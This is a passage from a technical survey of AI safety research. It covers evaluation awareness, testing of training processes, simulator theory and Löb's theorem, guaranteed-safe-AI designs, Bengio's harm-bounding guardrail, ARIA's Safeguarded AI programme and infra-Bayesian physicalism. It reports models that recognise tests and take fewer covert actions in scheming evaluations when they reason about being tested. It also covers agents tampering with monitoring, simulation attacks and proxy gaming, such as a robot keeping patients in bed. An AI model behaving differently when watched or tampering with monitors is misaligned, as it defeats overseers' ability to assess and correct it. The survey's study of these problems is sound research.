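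Counting how often models mention being tested misses many of the cases in which they recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* reports that models without explicit reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could use the internal activations of every model it examined to separate tests from ordinary use, while a judge found no mention of a test in more than 93.9% of the models' responses. The classifier test used 100 ordinary conversations and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark, so the classifiers may partly have detected the subject matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a new model mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in ordinary use, except on a jailbreak test. The model's developers note that it may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

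Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point between the two settings. But according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), models in tests for scheming took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and interventions that removed this reasoning could increase the covert actions. Tests would therefore make those models look safer than they are. The effect seems to depend on the model and the kind of test, so low rates elsewhere are weak evidence about a new agent.

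More realistic tests reduce the signs that a model knows it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared three such signs in GPT-5.2. They appeared roughly a hundred to a thousand times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic, while their rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of the real-traffic rates. But some clues come from the task itself. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many tests involve high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. Given such a task, a model could reasonably suspect a test even if every other detail were realistic.

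### Testing the training process

In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes testing the process that produces a model instead of the model itself. This process is human-written code that trains and aligns a model on whatever data it receives. Developers would create many artificial worlds, each with its own training data and simulated inhabitants. In each world, they would run the process from the beginning, release the resulting model, and use a program to check for failure. The failure could be unfair treatment or an AI takeover, whose long-term consequences nobody could safely observe in reality.

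Kalai didn't present the theorem in detail, but the calculation for test runs applies if the worlds are independent draws from one distribution. A process that fails in one world out of twenty will fail in at least one of 59 worlds with probability 95%. If a process succeeds in all of 300 worlds, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most about 1% of worlds from that distribution.

Applying this result to the real world requires assuming, as Kalai openly says, that the real world is a plausible draw from the same distribution. He thinks testing in a broad range of worlds is more likely to catch problems than testing in a single attempted copy of the real one, because a mistake in the copy would leave no guarantee. That is a good reason to vary the worlds, but the designers choose the distribution, and every world they can simulate is simpler than the one that contains their computers.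 If they give the real world's features too little weight, the 1% figure does not apply to it. We also can't estimate the error by sampling, because there is only one real world.

The proposal has an advantage that Kalai doesn't mention. A model that has learned only from an artificial world has no other world to compare it with, so it lacks the usual signs that it is being tested. It might still detect that its world is oddly simple.

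Cost is a serious obstacle, because 300 worlds require 300 training runs. If developers use small models to save money, the results may not apply to large ones. They would also need new worlds each time they revised the process. If 20 candidate processes each fail in 1% of worlds, there is a 63% chance that at least one will complete 300 independent worlds without a failure. Kalai called the work an idea without a paper, loosely based on research from 2021, and listed efficiency and the design of the simulators among the open problems.

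### Language models as simulators

Some researchers think a language model is itself a simulator. To predict how a text continues, it may have to represent the people and processes that could have written it, which these researchers call simulacra. On this view, the danger comes from simulacra that pursue harmful goals, and a safe simulator never produces one. Marks (2024) tries to formalize this view in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*.

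Marks starts from the Cartesian frame, a table that Scott Garrabrant devised to describe an agent in its environment. Each row is an option for the agent, each column is a possible state of the environment, and each entry is the world that results. An agent can ensure a property if some row contains only worlds with that property. For the hospital robot, the rows are the lift and the ramp, and the columns are a working lift and a stalled one. The robot can ensure delivery by taking the ramp. Marks adds one dimension for each further agent and calls the result a Cartesian object. With a porter who may block the ramp, there are eight worlds, and the robot can no longer ensure delivery. As written, Marks's formula for what an agent can ensure covers every state of the environment but omits the other agents' choices, which are also needed to determine a world.

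Marks then models text generation as a repeated step. The simulator selects a Cartesian object whose simulacra are no more complex than a fixed limit, where a simulacrum's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The simulator uses the history so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, draws a token, and appends it to the history. These are definitions, and no theorem connects them to a trained network. Marks assumes that networks contain simulacra of this kind.

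The central argument asks whether one agent can prove that another is safe by inspecting its design. It borrows a result about agents that build other agents, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published in 2013. Suppose $A^1$ builds $A^0$, which takes an action $b$ only after proving that $b$ leads to the goal $G$. From the design, $A^1$ can verify that $A^0$ acts only on such proofs. To conclude that the goal will be met, $A^1$ must also be able to prove

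$$\Box_0(b\to G)\ \to\ (b\to G)\quad\text{for every action } b,$$

where $\Box_0$ means "has a proof from the axioms of $A^0$". This states that whatever $A^0$ proves about its actions is true.

Löb's theorem shows why this is a problem if both agents have the same axioms. By the theorem, a sufficiently strong system that can prove "if $\varphi$ has a proof in this system, then $\varphi$ is true" can also prove $\varphi$. An agent that could prove the displayed formula could therefore prove that every action leads to the goal, including the disastrous ones. The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent system can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

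Löb's theorem is a proved result, but its application to language models is informal. Marks argues that the theorem carries over because simulating an optimiser amounts to creating one. The paper's abstract states that proving alignment by inspection is impossible, but the main text states only that it "might be impossible". The weaker wording is better supported for three reasons. First, an agent with stronger axioms can prove that a weaker agent's proofs are reliable, just as standard set theory proves that the theorems of arithmetic are true, though each generation of agents must then be weaker than its creator. Second, the obstacle concerns trust in another agent's reasoning, and a verifier can often check behaviour directly instead, as with a certificate for a drone's controller. Third, there is no evidence that the characters in a language model act only on formal proofs.

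Marks concludes that we should settle for informal guarantees and proposes a method called partial simulation extrapolation. It uses a weak simulator $P$ that seems safe, such as a model like GPT-4, and a stronger simulator $S$. Each prompt comes with a condition $c$ that describes which outcomes people prefer. $P$ runs the prompt first, and this simulation may be less detailed, cover only part of the simulacrum, or stop early. An evaluator, itself a simulacrum inside $P$, then judges whether the result respects $c$, and the prompt goes to $S$ only if the evaluator approves. Marks compares this to imagining how a friend would react to a gift before buying it.

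The paper describes the evaluator's approval as a "partial proof", but it gives no rules for such proofs and no probability that an approved simulacrum is safe. It also warns that the evaluator may misjudge a simulacrum too complex for $P$ to represent, and that a simulacrum that is harmless at low complexity may change abruptly at a higher one. Both problems are serious because a simulation relation transfers a safety bound only if the model we check can do everything the deployed system can do, and $P$ is deliberately less capable than $S$. An approval is therefore closer to a test run than to a proof. Developers could measure how often approvals are right by using an old model to screen prompts for a newer one whose behaviour they already know. The resulting error rate would apply to a still stronger simulator only if nothing important changed between generations.

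## Safety designs that check actions against a world model

In Marks's proposed screening method, a weaker simulator approves or rejects each prompt but gives no probability that the result is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that would supply this probability. In these designs, a checking program lets the AI's output reach the world only if the program can show that the risk is acceptably low. This position paper sets out a research programme, not a working system.

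### Three components and their levels

The designs need a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a formal description of how the environment responds to the AI's actions, and the verifier is the program or procedure that produces the guarantee. For the hospital robot, the world model would cover the lift, the corridors and the people in them. The specification might allow late medicine on at most 1% of mornings and a collision on at most one in a million, and the verifier would compute upper probabilities and compare them with those limits. Without a world model, the verifier could check only relations between the robot's inputs and outputs, such as "never command a speed above 2 metres a second", so it could not check whether anyone gets hurt.

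Under the definition, the specification should also reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
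|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

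They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at least level 8. At level 6, a tester who stops after a week doesn't know how much remains untested. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains untested, and at level 9 the true probability of failure never exceeds the stated bound.

A world model at level 4 is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, which means that a simulation relation matches everything physics allows with something the model allows. Level 5 uses the set of every distribution, and it can support guarantees about the system itself. For example, if an AI translates a program from one language to another, a verifier can prove that the new program behaves like the old one on every permitted input, whatever the world is like. When the reward depends on the world, as it does for a robot delivering medicine, level 5 guarantees only the worst reward.

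A single design can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a rougher model of the people around it. A guarantee about outcomes is then only as reliable as the weakest part of the model it depends on. For example, even if a robot's brakes are proven to work, the robot could still hit someone if its model is wrong about how fast people walk.

### Where sets of probabilities enter

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and point out that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest that the world model should instead contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier should check the specification against all of them. Suppose nobody in a corridor moves faster than 1.5 metres a second, and the robot can stop within one second and 0.4 metres.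 If it brakes whenever someone comes within 2 metres, the gap closes by at most 1.9 metres before it stops. The verifier can therefore prove that the robot will stop before it can hit anyone, without predicting where people will go.

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, had earlier built a whole safety plan around such sets. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he proposed that people and AI systems build an infra-Bayesian world model together, which amounts to a large class of models. AI systems would then search for a policy and for a proof that it is safe in every member of the class. The plan assumes that people can understand a model that is accurate enough for the task, that they can state conditions that make a catastrophe unlikely, and that a verifier can check those conditions in time. He expected that any false assumption would show before deployment.

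Dalrymple later specified the state of belief as a convex, compact, down-closed set of subprobability distributions. A subprobability distribution gives the outcomes non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. Gelb used such distributions for Newcomb's problem, where the missing probability stood for a contradiction. Convex means the same as for a credal set, that every mixture of two members is also a member. For a finite list of outcomes, compact means that the set is closed and bounded, so some member attains the worst case. With infinitely many outcomes, compactness also stops probability from drifting away towards ever more remote ones. Down-closed means that lowering any of a member's weights gives another member:

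$$\theta\in K\ \text{ and }\ 0\le\theta'(\omega)\le\theta(\omega)\ \text{for every }\omega\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\theta'\in K.$$

Adding these smaller distributions never changes the upper probability of harm, since lower weights can't raise a maximum. Adding them also ensures that two sets with the same upper bounds for every non-negative quantity are identical.

Down-closed sets also overlap when ordinary credal sets would not. Suppose one model puts the probability of a fault between 0.1 and 0.3, and another puts it between 0.4 and 0.6. No probability distribution satisfies both. In the down-closed versions, the first model allows a weight of at most 0.3 on a fault and 0.9 on no fault, and the second allows at most 0.6 on each. The overlap allows at most 0.3 on a fault and 0.6 on no fault, so every member is missing at least 0.1 of its probability, which is a sign that the models conflict.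 A verifier would have to check for such conflicts, because the combined upper probability of a fault, 0.3, is too low if the second model is right.

Convex sets appeal to davidad mainly because they compose. If one set describes the lift and others describe the corridor after each thing the lift might do, chaining them gives another convex set that describes the whole route. Different teams can therefore write different parts of a large model.

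The plan also depends on how wide the set is. According to a commenter on the proposal, the hope is that the set will be wide enough for any harmful policy to fail in at least one member, but narrow enough for some useful policy to pass in all of them. The commenter added that if this works at all, it should work in a toy example, and reported that Dalrymple agreed. About two years later, someone who had helped write a public explanation of the plan said their main concern was still the lack of any prototype.

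### A bound on harm under an unknown hypothesis

People would have to write and audit that world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a list of hypotheses and uses data to learn which are plausible. Each hypothesis gives a probability of harm, which is defined as a yes-or-no event $H$. Before each action, a guardrail computes an upper limit on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the limit exceeds a chosen threshold.

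They introduce the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could overlook a danger that only the correct member predicts. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper limit, because the correct member's prediction can't be above it.

Real hypotheses differ in plausibility. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. The invented numbers below show how the posterior can enter the calculation.

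| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

An ordinary Bayesian adds up the products and gets 0.048, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the action goes ahead. The cautious rule picks hypothesis 3, which has the largest product, and uses its probability of harm. That probability is 0.20, which is above the threshold, so the rule rejects the action.

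This rule has a guarantee if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Suppose the true hypothesis $\tau^*$ has a positive prior probability and no two hypotheses are the same distribution. With probability 1, $\tau^*$ then eventually has the highest posterior and keeps it. From that point on, the cautious choice $\tilde\tau$ satisfies

$$P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,P(H\mid\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ P(\tau^*\mid D)\,P(H\mid\tau^*)\quad\text{and}\quad P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\ \le\ P(\tau^*\mid D),$$

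where $D$ is the data. Together these give $P(H\mid\tilde\tau)\ge P(H\mid\tau^*)$, so the rule never understates the true risk after that point. But the theorem doesn't reveal when the point arrives. If hypothesis 4 is true and the data are still as in the table, the real risk is 0.90 and the rule reports 0.20.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on its earlier actions. The true hypothesis $\tau^*$ may then never dominate the others, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. Let $W_t=1/P(\tau^*\mid D_t)$ after $t$ observations. Bengio and colleagues show that $W_t$ is a supermartingale, like the certificates for drones, so its expected value never rises. The probability that $W_t$ ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$, so the posterior of $\tau^*$ stays at or above $\delta P(\tau^*)$ forever with probability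 at least $1-\delta$.

The guardrail uses this fact to decide which hypotheses to keep. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps the $n$-th if

$$P(\tau_n\mid D)\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(\tau_m\mid D).$$

The guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses it has kept. In the table, with $\alpha=0.2$ it keeps hypotheses 1 and 2, and the limit is 0.05. With $\alpha=0.05$ it also keeps hypothesis 3, and the limit rises to 0.20. With $\alpha=0.004$ it keeps all four, and the limit rises to 0.90.

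If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the limit is at or above the true risk for every action at every time. With that probability, the posterior of the true hypothesis stays above $\alpha$, and since the sum on the right is never more than 1, the guardrail never discards the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 and the designer wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. The designer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so $\alpha$ must be small enough for the hypothesis with the lowest prior among those the guarantee is meant to cover.

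### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list specifies which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible lists, and the agent initially considers them equally likely.

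The machine explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a limit, which is set at the average reward expected from the best arm. Arms with higher average rewards are therefore more likely to cause an explosion. An arm whose average equals the limit causes one on half of its pulls, an arm one point below on 16%, and an arm two points below on about 2%. An episode also ends after 25 pulls or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

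Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail that had access to the hidden list almost never allowed an explosion when its threshold was low enough. With a threshold of 0.1, even this guardrail allowed many. A limit on the risk of each action can be far too lax for a long task because the risk accumulates. A 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of an explosion, since $1-0.9^{25}\approx0.93$. To keep the risk of a whole episode at 5%, the threshold for each pull would have to be about 0.2%.

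The guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian average had no explosions at low thresholds but many at higher ones, where it generally got less reward than the guardrail that had the list. The cautious guardrail rejected almost everything when $\alpha$ was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rarely rejected anything when $\alpha$ was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the Bayesian average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions fail here, was about as conservative as the cautious guardrail with a low $\alpha$.

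Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ that small, the guardrail would probably reject almost everything. When $\alpha$ is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The computed limit still exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem requires, but this is misleading because, with a large $\alpha$, the successes came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, the guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk.

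### How the oracle differs from maximin

The highest risk among the hypotheses that the guardrail keeps equals the upper probability of harm over the credal set whose corners are those hypotheses. The guardrail therefore uses the worst case for harm, but the agent in the experiment judged reward by its Bayesian average. A maximin agent would use the worst case for reward too, and so be more cautious about actions that might only waste time.

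The two approaches also differ in their realizability assumptions. A maximin guarantee requires the credal set to contain the true distribution, which can be any member, however complicated. The oracle's guarantee requires the true distribution to be on a countable list and have a positive prior, and halving that prior halves the permitted $\alpha$. Each hypothesis on the list is a single distribution, so it must assign a probability to everything the agent observes, including the odd bits in Kosoy's string of bits, which a credal set can leave unspecified.

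If the truth is missing from the list and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Those hypotheses may predict harm poorly, because a hypothesis that is right about everything except a rare explosion fits ordinary data almost perfectly. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, without needing a prior on one complete and correct model. Such explanations would resemble Kosoy's causal laws, which also describe only part of the world.

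Data can't separate two hypotheses that agree on everything observed so far, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes. For example, an untried action could be harmless under one hypothesis and fatal under another. If the guardrail keeps the second hypothesis, it will reject the action forever, even if the action is safe. As one remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

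The same property offers some protection against tampering. Suppose one hypothesis counts all harm that occurs, and another counts only harm that the monitoring system records. They agree as long as the monitoring works, so with a small enough $\alpha$ the guardrail very probably keeps both. If the hypothesis about all harm counts tampering with the monitor as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

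All of this requires a way to compute the posteriors. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to approximate them and to search for the cautious hypotheses. They list the resulting errors as an open problem, because an agent could learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### What became of ARIA's programme

ARIA funded an attempt to build such designs, with Dalrymple as programme director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) called the central component a gatekeeper. Frontier AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of a task, train a controller that is easy to verify, and search for proofs that the controller stays within agreed limits. A formally verified proof checker would make the final check.

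The programme had three areas: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. It aimed to demonstrate, in at least one narrow field such as balancing an electricity grid, a verified system that beat existing operations on performance and robustness. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade the main developers of AI to use their most powerful systems only behind such safeguards. He thought they would agree if the research took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems captured more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

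By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning area. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills he had wanted a dedicated team to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants.

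ARIA also changed the programme's applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had started from the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress had falsified it. ARIA dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and prioritised cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. The programme's total budget is £59 million.

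The new programme thesis appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to the tools. She says the programme changed course partly because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient by helping people verify what AI systems produce, beginning with software, which AI agents write much faster than anyone can check. HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, provides a precedent. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

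Ammann still wants a common modelling language that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and lists imprecise probability among the programme's desired extensions. This part of Dalrymple's plan remains a research goal two years after the first thesis. The first applications hardly need such a language, since a program's behaviour follows largely from its code. Starting with software makes an early success more likely, but postpones the problem of modelling people, factories and economies.

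### Is the world too complicated to model?

Critics of Dalrymple's plan doubt that anyone can build the models it needs. One asked how the plan would certify a robot factory, which they saw as a minimum requirement for useful AI. Another asked whether a model of an ordinary computer would have to include every undiscovered security flaw. If the model leaves the flaws out, it doesn't cover an agent that finds one, but allowing for any flaw at any moment would rule out almost every action. Dalrymple proposes verifying the computers too. He has said the whole modelling project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which these critics found hard to believe.

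Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. As with a simulation relation that can break at any step, the bound becomes useless for a long enough task. Someone also has to justify the value of $\varepsilon$, which is as difficult as showing that a credal set contains the truth.

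They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated harmful plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible wherever the danger is serious. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker has to predict only the one course of events its plan relies on, whereas a verifier has to bound every course of events the AI could start. The AI's own model may also be in a form that nobody can audit. Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a formal model opens those assumptions to criticism. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but the bound that follows from them may still be too weak to use.

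A good model could also be too large for the verifier to check. Dalrymple accepts that existing model checkers won't scale, and he expects AI systems to guide the search for proofs. Interval models of the kind used for drones can give a valid bound in finite time. If the bound is too loose, the policy isn't deployed, and the project has wasted money without causing harm. Dalrymple put the chance that the whole plan would work in time at about 30%.

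### Can anyone specify harm?

To specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, designers would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. They can use a measurable stand-in instead, but a powerful optimiser may find actions that satisfy it and still hurt people. For example, a robot that has to minimise recorded falls on a hospital ward could keep the patients in bed.

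In reply, Dalrymple proposes specifying a few conditions that are sufficient for safety and leaving out the rest of human values. For example, a limit of 80 decibels protects a listener's hearing without any theory of what makes music good. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that an AI be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, and that AI systems can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them give different results.

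This approach suits physical harms better than manipulation. One critic argued that nobody can check whether an AI's arguments mislead people without first settling what people ought to value. Dalrymple proposed penalising any departure from what would have happened without the AI. If the model made a single prediction of human behaviour, the AI could reduce the penalty by forcing people to act as predicted. He therefore wants the model to leave human decisions open, as Knightian uncertainty, and expects that not interfering will then be the AI's best way to limit the largest possible departure. The critic answered that every useful action changes the future in countless small ways, and that the proposal doesn't explain how to measure a departure so that the AI can still do its work.

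### When the model is wrong

Even with a good specification, a proof covers only the behaviour that the world model allows. For example, a proof might assume that an AI under evaluation cannot reach the internet, when a flaw in the isolation software lets it do so. The proof would still be valid for its model, but it would offer no protection against what the AI does online.

Formally verified software has already failed in this way, when attackers exploited the physical properties of the hardware it ran on. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal to extend the proofs down to the chips and sensors, with devices that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. This would remove some assumptions, but the proofs would still assume that the chips behave as the physical model predicts.

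They also recommend a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two disagree. A self-driving car can't just switch off at speed, for example, so its backup must bring it to a safe stop. The backup also needs its own guarantee, under weaker assumptions. Designers can also authorise the AI for a short period at a time and require a new proof before each renewal, which leaves less for the verifier to prove. Both measures work best when errors show up early and do little damage at first. The monitor will detect a mistake too late if the first sign of it is an irreversible accident.

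## When the agent is part of the world it models

Most guarantees assume that the agent is outside its environment and connected to it only by actions and observations. A real robot's policy is a program running on a chip in the same building as the lift. A caretaker can unplug the chip, and an engineer can copy or rewrite the program. These events don't fit a model in which the agent always receives an observation and responds with an action that its policy chose. Researchers call the fixed boundary between agent and environment Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate.

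### What the boundary hides

Kosoy and Appel argue in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) that the boundary makes an agent's hypotheses longer. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, but a Cartesian agent needs to predict the pixels of its camera. Each of its hypotheses therefore needs a bridge rule, which translates physical states into the agent's observations and its actions into physical events. These rules are long, and learning theories usually favour short hypotheses.

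Suppose the agent halves a hypothesis's prior weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. The hypothesis "the laws of physics change when every pixel in the camera image is black" might take only ten bits more than ordinary physics, because an all-black image is easy to describe in pixels. It would then start with 1/1,024 of the weight of ordinary physics. Both hypotheses predict the same observations until someone covers the camera, so no earlier observation can lower that ratio. A physicist would give the hypothesis far less weight, since nothing in physics singles out that camera.

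Long bridge rules could also make an agent believe that it lives in a simulation. Kosoy explained this argument, which she credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a 2022 interview with Filan on AXRP (episode 14). Beings in some simpler universe might simulate the agent and write its observations where a short rule can find them. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter in total, it starts out $2^{100}$ times as likely. The simulators could then make a false prediction at a moment they choose, to provoke the agent into an irreversible action. The argument concerns idealised learners that weigh every computable hypothesis, and it is unclear how far it applies to trained networks.

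Goals are also difficult to define. If a Cartesian robot's reward depends on its observations, a photograph of a delivered parcel can earn the same reward as a delivery. If the reward depends on the patients themselves, the robot has to identify them in a model that may describe the world in terms of atoms.

### Which programs does the universe run?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the boundary by making each hypothesis a joint belief about physical states and computational universes. Each physical state, in a set $\Phi$, is a possible complete history of the universe. Each computational universe, in a set $\Gamma$, assigns an output to every program. For example, the program for $7\times9$ returns 63 in one computational universe and 16 in another. The joint belief is a convex, down-closed set of subprobability distributions over pairs $(y,x)$, with $y$ in $\Gamma$ and $x$ in $\Phi$.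 Dalrymple later proposed this kind of set for world models.

The bridge transform extends this belief to cover which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. This definition is broad enough that laying 63 tiles in a 7 by 9 grid counts as running a program that computes $7\times9$.

One example has a single program that outputs 0 or 1 and a world with two physical states, lamp on and lamp off. The agent assigns no probabilities to the program's output, but it knows how the lamp depends on that output.

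| Output | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The transform adds a third item to each pair, the set $\alpha$ of outputs that the physical world doesn't rule out. This set is $\{0,1\}$ if the universe isn't running the program, and $\{1\}$ if it is running the program and the output is 1. To test a belief over these triples, we choose a function $s$ from outputs to outputs, replace each output $y$ with $s(y)$, delete the cases where the new output is outside $\alpha$, and drop $\alpha$ from the remaining triples. The transform admits the belief if the result belongs to the original hypothesis for every choice of $s$.

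Consider a belief in which the output is 1. Let $u_{\text{on}}$ and $u_{\text{off}}$ be the weights of the cases where the program isn't running. If we leave the output alone, the second row of the table limits these weights to 0.9 and 0.1. If we change the output to 0, the cases where the program is running disappear, and the first row limits the remaining weights to 0.2 and 0.8. Both tests must succeed, so

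$$u_{\text{on}}+u_{\text{off}}\ \le\ \min(0.9,0.2)+\min(0.1,0.8)=0.3 .$$

Kosoy and Appel prove the general result for one program with two outputs. The upper probability that the universe isn't running the program is $1-d$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two rows. The agent can therefore conclude that the program is running with probability at least $d$, which is 0.7 here. This lower bound would be 1 if the lamp always showed the output, and 0 if the lamp didn't depend on the output at all.

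### Why one distribution is not enough

When someone asked whether ordinary probability would do, Kosoy replied that the transform would then degenerate, with more or less every program always running. For example, suppose the lamp is on half the time, whatever the program does, and the agent gives even odds to the program's two outputs. The natural belief is that the program isn't running, with weight 1/2 on each output. Changing every output to 0 puts weight 1 on that output, which is more than the 1/2 that the agent's distribution allows, so the belief fails the test. A belief in which the program isn't running can pass only if its probabilities add up to less than 1. Every distribution that adds up to 1 and passes therefore has the program running, although nothing in the world depends on it.

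With Knightian uncertainty about the output, the original set also contains distributions that assign probability 1 to each output, so the natural belief passes. The agent needs the same uncertainty about its own choices. If it assigns probability 1 to turning left, the hypothetical case in which it turns right has probability 0. The theory counts missing probability as the best possible reward, as in Gelb's model of Newcomb's problem, so turning right would get the highest possible value.

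### Finding the agent and its user

The program of most interest is the agent's own, which takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. Kosoy's example is a robot that may find itself in a red room, where it will raise its left or right hand. If, under a hypothesis, the robot's choice of hand after seeing the red room would make a physical difference, then the hypothesis predicts that the robot will see the room. This gives a formal test of whether an agent exists in a world and what it observes there, without a bridge rule.

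The test ignores the number of copies. Kosoy thinks this is right because there is no clear line between two computers and one computer that calculates every byte twice for reliability. When the agent compares policies, it also ignores any copy that someone has started with false memories. If it had to take such copies into account, it could never rely on its memory enough to learn.

Kosoy and Appel prove that the theory agrees with the older one where a boundary exists. Every policy has the same value in both theories if the causal law is of the kind used in infra-Bayesian learning theory and the agent's reward depends only on its own history. The proof covers finite sets and a fixed time horizon. It extends to an agent with a computer for running other programs, as long as those programs don't depend on the agent. It doesn't cover a predictor that simulates the agent, because the simulated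 agent also exists and what happens to it counts.

Other benefits remain conjectures. Kosoy told Filan that the 2021 work contains no regret bounds. She expects at least a simple one, under which an agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start which universe it was in, provided a harmless experiment reveals this. She also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe will tend to agree, because none of them privileges its own viewpoint. An AI would then conclude that it lives in a simulation only if its user, with the same evidence, would too. Kosoy and Appel expect simulation attacks to remain possible but to lose their overwhelming advantage.

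PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) is Kosoy's proposal for using the theory to build an AI that helps its user. The AI looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from running by acting differently. It then identifies the user among them, infers the user's goals, and pursues those goals.

The inference relies on a measure of intelligence from the 2021 work. An agent is intelligent relative to a goal if few randomly chosen policies would achieve the goal as well as the agent does. For a candidate goal $U$, the AI compares the user's actual policy $\pi^*$ with random policies $\pi$ and assigns

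$$\text{weight}(U)\ \propto\ \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_\pi\big[V_U(\pi)\ge V_U(\pi^*)\big]},$$

where $V_U$ is the value of a policy under $U$ and $K(U)$ is the number of bits needed to describe $U$. Suppose a nurse brings patients their medicine. The goal "patients get their medicine" takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in $2^{30}$ achieves it as well as she does, so its weight is $2^{10}$. The goal "make exactly these movements" fits her even better, with only one policy in $2^{50}$ doing as well, but takes 60 bits to describe. Its weight is $2^{-10}$, about a million times lower.

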